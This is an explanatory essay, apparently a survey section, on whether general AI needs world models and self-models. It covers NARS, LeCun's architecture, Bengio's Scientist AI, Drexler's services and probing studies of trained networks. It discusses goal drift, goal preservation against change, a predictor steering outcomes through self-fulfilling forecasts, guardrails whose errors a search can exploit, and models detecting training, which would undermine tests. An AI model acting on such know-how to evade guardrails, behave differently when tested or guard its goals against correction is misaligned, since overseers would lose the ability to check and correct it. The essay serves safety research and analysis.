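On this definition, a system that can answer questions about itself almost automatically has a self-model. A robot that looks up its maximum load before agreeing to move a piano has one, even if the answer comes from its instruction manual. A general AI would have to answer at least some questions like this, since people often need to say whether they can do a job and when they will finish it. So the argument works, but it shows only that certain facts about the system must be available, not that the system must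 use them when nobody is asking.

Another of Minsky's arguments comes closer to the claim about the self because it involves goals. He thought any really advanced problem-solving method would need planning, which means dividing a problem into parts and deciding how much effort to give each. The machine would therefore have to be able to represent and analyse its own goals and resources.

A chess program with ten minutes for 40 moves could spend 15 seconds on each, which takes no knowledge of itself beyond that rule. But it would waste time on moves where it had no real choice and have too little left for difficult positions. To do better, it needs some estimate of how much further thought would improve its move, which is information about its own thinking. This information helps more as problems become more varied and time gets shorter, but it wouldn't help AIXI, which has unlimited computing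 power.

Today's software agents do little explicit self-monitoring. Upreti and colleagues find that designs for agents based on language models usually lack a layer that monitors the whole run and steps in when it is going badly. The closest equivalent is a loop in which the agent reviews an answer and tries again, which usually fixes that answer without changing the overall course. Developers deploy such agents anyway, so explicit self-monitoring is not necessary for useful work. The lack of this layer is also weak evidence about what the underlying language model has learned about itself, which researchers measure separately.

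A self-model also does not have to be accurate. Minsky thought that a person's self-model has two loosely connected parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals and social matters. He thought this division explains why people report having a mind as well as a body. He expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about consciousness and free will as people are. The strength of a machine's beliefs on these subjects would be evidence only about its model of itself.

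### Dealing with people

A robot that lives with people has a further reason to represent itself, because people act on their beliefs about it. An owner who expects the robot to wash the dishes will leave them in the sink, but an owner who thinks its battery is flat may wash them first. To predict whether the dishes will still be dirty, the robot has to keep track of what the owner believes about it.

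This is the most convincing argument that an agent needs some kind of self in its model, and it also shows a limit of the 2025 theorem. The theorem assumes that transition probabilities stay the same, but people learn. An owner who has twice found broken glass may start putting the wine glasses on a high shelf. To predict this, a robot would need a record of its own reputation unless the change followed some simpler pattern, which it probably wouldn't with several people who talk to each other. But the robot needs a model of how it appears to others, which could leave out its actual goals as long as it includes the goals its owner attributes to it.

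The owner may also be predicting the robot, which is predicting the owner, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this regress by proving that there is a consistent set of predictions that already accounts for everyone's predictions of everyone else. An agent that consults it doesn't need to work through the levels one by one. However, no computer can run these ideal agents, and they all have to consult the same predictor. The paper suggests that an ordinary neural network trained on records of agents interacting does something similar in practice, because it returns a prediction straight away without simulating the regress, though that prediction may be wrong.

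A self-model could also help as a template for other minds. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano holds that consciousness is a simplified model of one's own attention, useful both for controlling it and for predicting other people. Meulemans and colleagues build on this idea with agents that expect similar agents to behave similarly. Suppose a robot estimates a 50% chance that it is the kind that gives way in corridors rather than the kind that pushes on, and an 80% chance that another robot of the same make is the same kind. If it observes itself giving way, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the other robot will give way from 50% to 80%.

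They show that this need not be assumed separately. A program that describes a universe is shorter if two agents in it share code, because the code has to be included only once. Any agent that gives more weight to shorter programs, as AIXI does, but uses them to describe universes that include itself, will therefore treat its own behaviour as evidence about its surroundings.

Such reasoning can change what an agent does. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate, because it expects to get 2 instead of 1. Cooperating can still be better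 when the copy is imperfect. If the two players choose alike with probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns p + 3(1 − p), so cooperating is better whenever p is above 3/4.

Not everyone accepts this as rational. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and one player's choice doesn't affect the other's, so defecting is still the rational choice under it. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent is part of its universe and doesn't act on it from outside, and that ignoring the evidence would make the agent's predictions worse.

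Even if they are right, the template works best when an agent is predicting copies or close relatives of itself. A robot that never gets tired would learn little about a tired owner by examining itself, and might do better with statistics on what people do after a long day at work. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an agent sees no connection between its own policy and its surroundings, modelling itself as part of the universe makes no difference to its behaviour. The template therefore helps an agent deal with some others, but general intelligence does not require it.

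### NARS, a system built around limits

Some researchers have designed systems on principles taken from human or animal minds. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, developed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, from a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) explain in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* that this means the system has fixed memory and processing power, and that problems can arrive at any moment and concern anything its formal language can express.

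Because NARS never has complete knowledge, it treats every belief as open to revision. Each belief carries two numbers:

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

The frequency, f, is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, w⁺/w, where w⁺ is the amount of supporting evidence and w is the total. The confidence, c, is w/(w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1. It measures how stable the frequency is likely to be as more evidence arrives. If a drawer has opened on 7 pulls out of 10, the belief that it opens has a frequency of 0.7 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After 70 successes in 100 pulls, the frequency is still 0.7, but the confidence is about 0.99.

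NARS works in short cycles. In each one, it selects a concept, then a task and a belief connected with that concept, and draws whatever conclusion its rules allow. It selects at random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be chosen. It then adjusts the priorities, and when a store is full, it drops the item with the lowest priority. Solving one problem takes many cycles, in an order that depends on everything else the system is doing, so NARS seldom solves the same problem in the same way twice.

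NARS represents itself with a term called SELF, which it handles like any other term. "I opened the door" and "John opened the door" have the same form, so the system can learn from what others do. In one demonstration, the researchers told NARS that Michael had sold a car and then become rich. It formed the belief that people who sell a car get rich, with a confidence of only 0.31. When they gave it the goal of being rich, it derived the goal of selling a car. Examples of people who sold cars and stayed poor would lower the frequency of that belief.

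At first, SELF means only the system's built-in operations, or as Wang and colleagues put it, "*I* am whatever I can do and feel". Its meaning grows as the system learns what its operations achieve, what it is made of and how others treat it. NARS also has a form of inner experience. It registers which concepts it has been considering and where its conclusions came from, so it can later answer questions about them. It also continuously measures how closely events match its goals, and it can reason about this measure as a feeling. Regret, for example, combines dissatisfaction, the idea of a past event and the idea that the system caused it.

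Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose system needs a notion of self. NARS shows how one could develop from experience instead of being built in, but not that it is necessary. The researchers call the mechanism preliminary, and the car example is very small. Comparing versions of NARS with and without the SELF term on a wide range of tasks would be a better test of whether a general-purpose system needs a notion of self.

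### LeCun's design and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun's proposal centres on the world model and deals less with the self. In a position paper, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn to reason and plan at several levels of detail, and proposed an architecture for autonomous agents. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the architecture as six modules.

Suppose a robot built this way has to dry a wine glass. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task, and the perception module estimates the current state of the glass, the cloth and the robot's grip. The actor proposes a series of movements. The world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module gives those states a score, which LeCun (2022) calls "discomfort" in slides from a talk. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. Every module is differentiable, meaning the system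 can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect the result. The actor can therefore adjust the movements in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, rather than try sequences at random.

This design is agent-like in the full sense, with a model, something like goals and a search for good actions. But the goals are in the cost module, and the world model predicts states of the world. The world model would surely have to cover the robot's arm, but the design doesn't require it to represent the robot's goals.

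The cost module has two parts, according to lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024). The first calculates an intrinsic cost in a fixed way. The second, a trainable critic, learns to predict future values of that cost. A robot might have a fixed aversion to damage and learn from experience that damp hands and thin glass tend to lead to it. Its behaviour would change a great deal as it learned, but it would still ultimately be avoiding damage. None of NARS's goals are fixed in this way.

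LeCun left Meta to build systems of this general kind at a company called AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that AMI raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that AMI was building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. He thinks large language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from text.

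The talk and the investment show that people take the idea seriously, but not that it works. More success by language models at exams or programming would not refute LeCun, who already grants that they are good with symbols. A fairer test would compare how quickly a robot controlled by a language model and one built on AMI's principles learn unfamiliar chores. Even if AMI's robot learned faster, the result would support the claim about world models more than the claim about a self.

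### Wang and Muehlhauser on guarantees

If general intelligence works as Wang thinks, the plan to prove an AI safe before building it looks hopeless. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), discussed this with Wang in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Muehlhauser wanted safety research to move ahead of research on making AI more capable. Wang disagreed, because he thought nobody could work out how to make a general AI safe without first understanding how to build one.

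Part of the disagreement was about what counts as intelligence. Muehlhauser defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, a definition that covers both AIXI and NARS. By Wang's definition, AIXI isn't intelligent because it never has to cope with limited resources, and conclusions about AIXI need not apply to systems that do.

Wang's main argument is that an adaptive system can develop goals that conflict with its original ones. It derives new goals from old ones using beliefs formed from experience. Since those beliefs may be wrong or incomplete, the new goals need not follow logically from the original ones. NARS also divides its attention among goals, so an original goal can gradually lose priority without the system ever deciding to abandon it. A robot told to keep the kitchen tidy might learn that cooking makes a mess, adopt the goal of preventing cooking,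 and pursue it long after tidiness has become a low priority. Its designers could rule this out only by controlling everything it experiences, which is impossible in practice.

Wang therefore expects safety to come mainly from education. The designer can choose any initial goals, but systems with the same design and goals can turn out very differently after different experiences. Education would make them safer but couldn't guarantee their safety. Nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never commit a crime, and Wang thinks nobody can require a similar guarantee for AI. A theory of how to educate such systems would have to come largely from working with young ones.

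Muehlhauser agreed that an AI's intermediate goals would change with experience but expected an advanced AI to protect its final goals. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. For example, an agent that wants a tidy kitchen has a reason to keep wanting one, because it can foresee that the kitchen will otherwise become less tidy. Muehlhauser added that knowing a capable system's final goals would let people predict roughly what its actions would achieve.

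This reply depends on the kind of agent. To act on Bostrom's reason, a system must represent its own final goals, predict that they might change, and be able to prevent the change. That requires the kind of self-model that the self claim describes. A system without one could not notice its goals drifting, and NARS, which has one, does not firmly distinguish final goals from other goals. However, LeCun's design suggests that Wang was too quick to infer changing goals from adaptation. A designer can try to keep the final goal fixed and let everything else learn, so that the agent does not have to protect it. Nobody has shown that this works in a generally capable system.

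Wang's second argument would hold even if goals never changed. A system with limited knowledge can do damage through ignorance in a new situation. A robot whose goal is to keep everyone safe could still mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Wang conceded that designers might get their guarantee if they fixed the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but said the result would be an ordinary computer program, not an intelligent system.

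That concession leaves room for some of the later work on guaranteed safe AI. A speed limit that keeps a robot from hitting a toddler doesn't depend on the robot's goals or what it has learned, provided the limit is outside the robot's control. Wang's objection applies to guarantees about how an adaptive mind will develop, so it doesn't rule out guarantees about a narrow set of that mind's physical effects.

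The two ended the discussion without agreeing. One reader commented that Wang's argument, if correct, was a reason not to build such systems, because people often fail at educating children. Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people, which led a third to ask how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

### What the resemblance leaves out

None of these arguments includes the claim that a general AI would have human feelings or a human body. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that it must resemble human intelligence in certain fundamental ways but not in every way. They would copy a human feature only if there is a reason for every intelligent system to have it, because some features of human thought may be accidents of history. Forgetting meets this standard if every system has limited storage,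 while hunger does not, even though a robot needs some equivalent to keep its battery charged.

In Wang and colleagues' account of NARS, even the features with human names differ from their human counterparts. The bodily sensations they have in mind for a robot are its energy level, damage to its parts and the state of its network connection. Its tendency to seek pleasure is a setting that engineers can turn up or down. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang likewise said that a general AI would follow roughly the same principles as the human mind but would not behave like a typical person, because its body, initial motives and experience could all be different.

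People can usually guess what a stranger will do because they share the stranger's needs and physical limits. A machine that reasons very much like a person might share neither, so the resemblance is much less reassuring than it may sound.

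## The case that intelligence needs no model, or no agent

Some researchers reject the idea that a general AI must be an agent with a world model. Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can do without the model. Jeff Hawkins, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Drexler hold that a machine can have the model, or most of the ability it brings, without being an agent. Both claims could be true. The first Roomba cleaned houses without a map of them, and weather forecasting software models the atmosphere without pursuing goals of its own.

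### Brooks's layered robots

Robots of the 1970s typically built a model of the room from camera images, planned a route through the model, and only then moved. Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart stopped to calculate for 10 to 15 minutes after every metre. In 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, and moving a chair during one of the pauses could have invalidated the plan.

Brooks, then at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that this approach left out most of the difficulty, which lies in turning a camera image into facts a program can reason about. A program might work out that a person can stand on a chair to reach some bananas, but only because a researcher had already described the room to it in a few simple facts. Brooks also pointed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that see and move around, and very little time after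 that to produce expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can see and move around. That inference is shaky, since the time evolution took to produce an ability is only loose evidence of how hard it is to engineer.

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes robots that Brooks's group had built in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle, with an object at half the distance pushing four times as hard. Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. A second layer chose a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the lowest layer added its pushes to that direction. A third layer detected distant places to head for and overrode the random wandering. Obstacle avoidance could still divert the robot, so the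 third layer measured how far the wheels had actually taken it and corrected the course.

Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its can-finding routine lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's routines monitored the wheels and started reaching when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it and carried on, because no part of the robot held a plan that this could disrupt.

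Brooks said that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need to keep a copy. He later complained that critics had taken him to reject all representation. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he accepted partial models of the world but objected to explicit representations of goals and to the traditional kind of representation, in which a machine keeps a list of separate objects and tracks each one over time.

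Virgo and colleagues cite a similar case from artificial life among the apparent counterexamples to the good regulator theorem. In a simulation that Randall Beer published in 2003, circles and diamonds fall one at a time towards an agent that can move only left and right. The agent has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds, using seven distance sensors and a small neural network that Beer produced by artificial evolution. It moves under the falling shape, scans back and forth across it, and then either stays or leaves. Beer swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall to find out when the agent committed to catching or avoiding, and found that it did so gradually. An observer could still attribute beliefs to this agent, though perhaps only trivial ones.

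### Where the theorems answer Brooks

Herbert does one job and cannot be given another. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that succeed often enough at long sequences of varied goals, so it does not apply to Herbert or to Beer's agent. Their second theorem supports Brooks's position, because it shows that agents need no model for goals they must achieve immediately.

However, Richens and colleagues read Brooks as claiming that all intelligent behaviour can arise this way, and they do answer that claim with their first theorem. The reason is that a robot can sense only the present. It can look at a glass to find out where it is, but not what would happen if it fell. The world can therefore replace a state representation, but it can replace a world model only if the robot is free to try things and see what happens. Trying things does little harm when the robot is only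 bumping into walls, but a robot that carries glasses may break them.

In Brooks's own laboratory, his student Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto that needed a map to go to a chosen landmark on request. Each landmark on the map had its own small process, linked to those of its neighbours, and there was no central store. A request spread from the chosen landmark through these links until it reached the robot's present position. Toto fits Brooks's later position because its map was a partial model in a layered robot. It also fits the theorem because the robot needed the map when it had to serve more than one goal.

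The theorem is compatible with two of Brooks's points. The first is that an agent doesn't need a separate component for its model. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents able to handle many tasks have largely borne out his view. The second is that a robot can keep records outside itself. Suppose a drawer sticks, and its owner has chalked on it that it opens seven times in ten. A robot that can read the chalk and do the arithmetic will place the right bets, and the extraction procedure will return 0.7. The theorem still holds because the chalk is part of the state that the agent observes, but the number is stored on the drawer, so the robot loses it if someone wipes off the chalk.

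External records can replace memory too. An agent in Yamin and colleagues' corridor needed memory only because the fork looked the same whichever controls were in force. If it could have dropped a pebble there after trying one arm, and nobody moved the pebble, it could have managed without memory. People use shopping lists the same way.

### Hawkins on maps without goals

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the neuroscience company Numenta, believes the human brain already keeps its world model apart from its goals. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) is about the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up about 70% of the brain's volume. He thinks the neocortex consists of roughly 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns models of many objects.

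When a finger touches a mug, for example, a column combines what the finger feels with where it is on the mug. If the finger then moves up, the column predicts that it will meet the rim. Many columns make such predictions at once, from different fingers and from the eyes, and they settle on "mug" by something like a vote. A column's model therefore predicts the result of a movement, as a world model in the strict sense must.

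Hawkins argues that fear, hunger and ambition come from older parts of the brain, and that the neocortex only supplies a map. A general can use a map to surround an army and a trader can use the same map to sell cloth, so the map doesn't determine the goal. He concludes that an artificial neocortex would have no urge to survive or take over unless somebody added one.

The division is too clean as a description of the brain's anatomy. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fire according to how much the monkey values the juice on offer. So the cortex represents value as well as the shapes of objects such as mugs. But engineers do not have to copy the brain's wiring. LeCun's design, for instance, puts the world model and the costs in separate modules.

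A harder problem is that Hawkins's columns learn by moving, and something has to choose the movements. He accepts that an intelligent machine would need some motivation to explore, but insists that its designers would have to supply it, since learning a model doesn't create motives. His claim that a model and goals can be separated is weaker than the claim that a machine could become intelligent with no goals.

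### Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a predictor that never has to explore. He calls it Scientist AI. The version that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to compute the probability of an answer. In symbols,

P(y|x, D) = Σ_z P(y|x, z, D) P(z|x, D)

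where y is a possible answer, x is the context of the question, D is the data and z is a theory. The system should believe an answer to the extent that probable theories support it.

Suppose someone thinks a dishwasher has a 50% chance of being quiet, then learns that three online reviewers call it quiet. Each reviewer calls a quiet machine quiet 90% of the time and a noisy one quiet 30% of the time. If the reviewers wrote independently, the chance that the machine is quiet rises to 96%. If two of them copied the third, the three reviews count as one, and the chance is only 75%. If the evidence leaves independence and copying equally likely, the chance is 86%.

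An ordinary language model learns from the same reviews what the next reviewer will probably write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this imitation by relabelling the training data. Most text is labelled as a record that somebody said something, and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations are labelled as facts. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the records, always including the possibility that what the person said is true. A second component, the Predictor, gives each statement a probability. The system then uses a story in which a computer begs its owner not to switch it off as evidence about the author, rather than as an example to imitate.

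The second safeguard, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, restricts training. The training data are fixed in advance, and nobody may reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Even choosing the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release would break the rule, because a predictor can improve its record by making the world easier to predict. Events after release can be included in the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

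Ordinary code around the Predictor filters its answers. Before releasing an answer, the code queries the Predictor for the probability p of a specified harm if the answer is released, and again if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set limit or more. For example, an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would raise the log-odds by about 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block it.

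This check is only as good as the Predictor, so the paper also tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Its main theorem says that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. According to the paper, nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

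The argument that R is tiny relies on serious harm needing many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share in the illustration is so small almost entirely because the errors are independent. If a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge more generally that harmful Predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors happen to lie in directions the training objective barely penalises.

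The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse by people, honest mistakes that aren't coordinated, or agents built on top of the Predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

By late 2026 LawZero had published theory and some experiments, but no working Scientist AI. The July 2026 paper specifies what the relabelling of data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's other listed work includes a study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Training sometimes involves such disturbances, so a model might be able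 to use them to detect whether it is in training, which would be a problem for anyone testing it.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio agreed that an early version would be a "scrappy system" to which the mathematics probably wouldn't apply.

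### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could reach a superhuman level as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources.

Someone who wants a new kitchen could ask one service for layouts, another for a wiring check and a third for prices. Each delivers its result and stops, and the owner chooses. Drexler applied the same idea to AI research, arguing that if services design, train and test new services, AI can improve rapidly without any one system improving itself or having a reason to keep running. Some services may be agents in the behavioural sense, such as a robot that fits the cupboards, but their goals end with the job.

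This proposal only partly avoids the 2025 theorem. A service that just checks wiring isn't general, so it needn't contain a model of anything else. But the theorem applies to anything that turns goals and observations into actions. If the whole collection of services could carry out any long instruction without help, someone could run the extraction on it and recover a world model. If people make some of the decisions, part of that model may be in their heads.

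Dividing a job up is also harder when its parts depend on each other. In a kitchen renovation, moving the sink changes the plumbing, the price and the layout, so something has to keep track of the whole plan. Drexler would assign this to a planning service that proposes plans for people to approve. That works for a kitchen, but in a company that makes thousands of connected decisions a day, either waiting for people's approval slows the work or the planner gets authority to act without it.

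### Whether tools turn into agents

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a tool AI works out options and leaves people to act on them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It finds and displays a route, which the driver can ignore. Scientist AI is close to an oracle, and many of Drexler's services are tools.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete both. One reason is economic, since a trading program that has to wait for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The other is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and thinking, because it can decide which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop.

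Suppose an oven has a dial with 1,000 settings and blows the fuse at every setting above some unknown point. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining settings each time, and find the point in ten tests. A system that gets test results in random order needs about 670 tests on average.

Drexler answers that customers pay for finished tasks, which bounded services can deliver just as fast. A system can also learn by trial and error during training and still do only a bounded job afterwards. Bengio and colleagues answer that their system may search databases and run experiments, as long as code that people can inspect chooses the searches and experiments. If a trained component picks the tools, it must be judged only on whether the answer becomes more accurate, never on an effect on the world. Inspectable code could also run the oven test in ten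 steps, by using the Predictor to find the most informative setting.

The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up better than its opponents hoped. Bengio himself told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. Many of these agents would still suit Drexler, since an agent that fixes one software bug and stops is a bounded service. Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, but his nonprofit can't afford that at the largest scale. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him, reports that critics think the design may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

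Another objection is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent with a few lines of code. The code lists the available actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to get the dishes clean by eight, carries out the best one, and repeats. The result is a model-based agent, with the predictor as its model and the loop as its planner. This machine has a goal even though the predictor inside it has none, just as a general can use Hawkins's map to plan an attack.

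Bengio accepts this and plans to use it. The same predictor would estimate both the chance that an action achieves the user's goal and the chance that it causes harm, and the code would reject harmful actions. But a powerful search could find this guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a search through 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Bengio would therefore train the part that proposes actions together with the guardrail, so that it avoids cases where the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. He believes the same kind of mathematical guarantee can cover the resulting agent, but the July 2026 paper doesn't prove this. The design also doesn't prevent someone from removing the guardrail.

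Predictions can also change what they predict, even when nobody builds a feedback loop. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives it a 25% to 75% chance of moving up, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the counter towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. All of these forecasts would be correct, so honesty alone doesn't prevent steering.

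They answer that training gives the Predictor no reason to favour 10. The Predictor treats its own published answer as one more event and works out what would follow from each possible answer. If several answers would prove correct, the surrounding code picks one by a rule that people can check, such as the lowest predicted harm. They also show that a fully consequence-invariant predictor couldn't steer the counter to 10 in this example. Its forecasts would have to be symmetric about zero, so any upward push at 9 would come with an equal downward push at −9. Reaching 10 from −9 requires an upward push. However, the same symmetry allows steering towards zero. The result also applies to an ideal predictor, while the design requires consequence invariance only of the training process.

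On this view, the claim about the self is partly right. A predictor whose answers affect the world needs a small self-model, because it must represent those answers to predict well. That self-model contains the predictor's published answers but no goals.

The last objection is that predicting people requires modelling agents. A system that forecasts a burglar's next move has to represent what the burglar wants and how burglars plan, and a good enough model of a planner might do some planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that representing a goal is different from pursuing one. If the Predictor explained its data by positing a hidden, malicious agent, people could find that agent among its stated explanations. The Predictor would also predict that the agent would do harm, so the guardrail would block more answers.

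That reply works for explanations the system can put into words. A trained network might also contain a planning process that produces plausible explanations without appearing in them, and that understates certain risks. Bengio and colleagues admit that they haven't fully solved this. Their case for such a network depends on C × R being small, and they suggest testing this by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the search couldn't prove that claim even if it found none.

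## What has been found inside trained systems

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not establish whether any particular trained network meets its conditions, or whether the network uses the information that an observer could extract from its choices. Researchers looking for answers inside trained networks have found records of the world in several, and in one case a plan, but also networks that do a task almost perfectly and fail when the task changes slightly.

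### Reading a state and altering it

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. The numbers it calculates along the way are its activations, and researchers call the reading of a state from them probing. Suppose they want to know whether a kitchen robot's network keeps track of a drawer. They record its activations while the drawer is sometimes open and sometimes shut, then train a small separate program, the probe, to tell the two apart. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives each possible answer k a score

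lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns. Its guess is the answer with the highest score. If the guesses are good on new recordings, the activations carry information about the drawer.

A large probe might learn to compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers therefore keep probes small and train the same probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network, for comparison. Even a good result shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The casing of a wall thermostat warms up with the room, so anyone could estimate the temperature by touching it, but the casing plays no part in switching on the heat. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls a representation "inert" if a probe can decode it but it doesn't causally affect the response,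 and "deployable" if it does.

Researchers can test whether a network uses information by altering the activations that encode it. For example, they might add the weights for "open" to the robot's activations while the drawer is shut. If the robot then reaches straight into the closed drawer, the alteration has affected its behavior. If nothing changes, either the robot doesn't use that information or the researchers altered the wrong copy of it. An alteration can also disrupt a network just because it is large, so careful researchers compare its effects with those of random alterations of the same size.

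### A board inside a game-playing network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that there was a board. After training on 20 million random games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a second network, whose training data left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, was almost as accurate on games it had never seen.

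Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, but two-layer probes were wrong about only 1.7%. On an untrained network, the two-layer probes were wrong about more than 25%. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe read one disc as having changed colour, and compared the network's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The alteration worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce.

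Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes also work if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that a probe using this method can read the board with more than 99% accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

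The board by itself is a state representation, not a world model. But a network that receives only moves needs some information about how discs flip to represent the board correctly, so it must also have at least part of a world model.

### Routes that break down under detours

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a program tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

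The same paper tests networks that give driving directions in Manhattan. Each network received a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and learned to predict the next turn. One of them, trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between pairs of the city's 4,580 intersections, found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs. A probe could read the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

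The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The network's routes were valid 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. Training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance per turn puts a detour in roughly one route in three, and about one in three failed. That suggests a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

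A network trained on 91 million random walks through the city did much better. At least 97% of its routes were valid even when half the turns were detours, and 74% were valid when three quarters were. A network trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes did worse than the first network, with 52% of its routes valid when each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. Random walks include wrong turns and what comes after them, which efficient routes leave out.

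Even the network trained on random walks often allowed different routes onward from an intersection depending on how it had got there, although the streets ahead were the same. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

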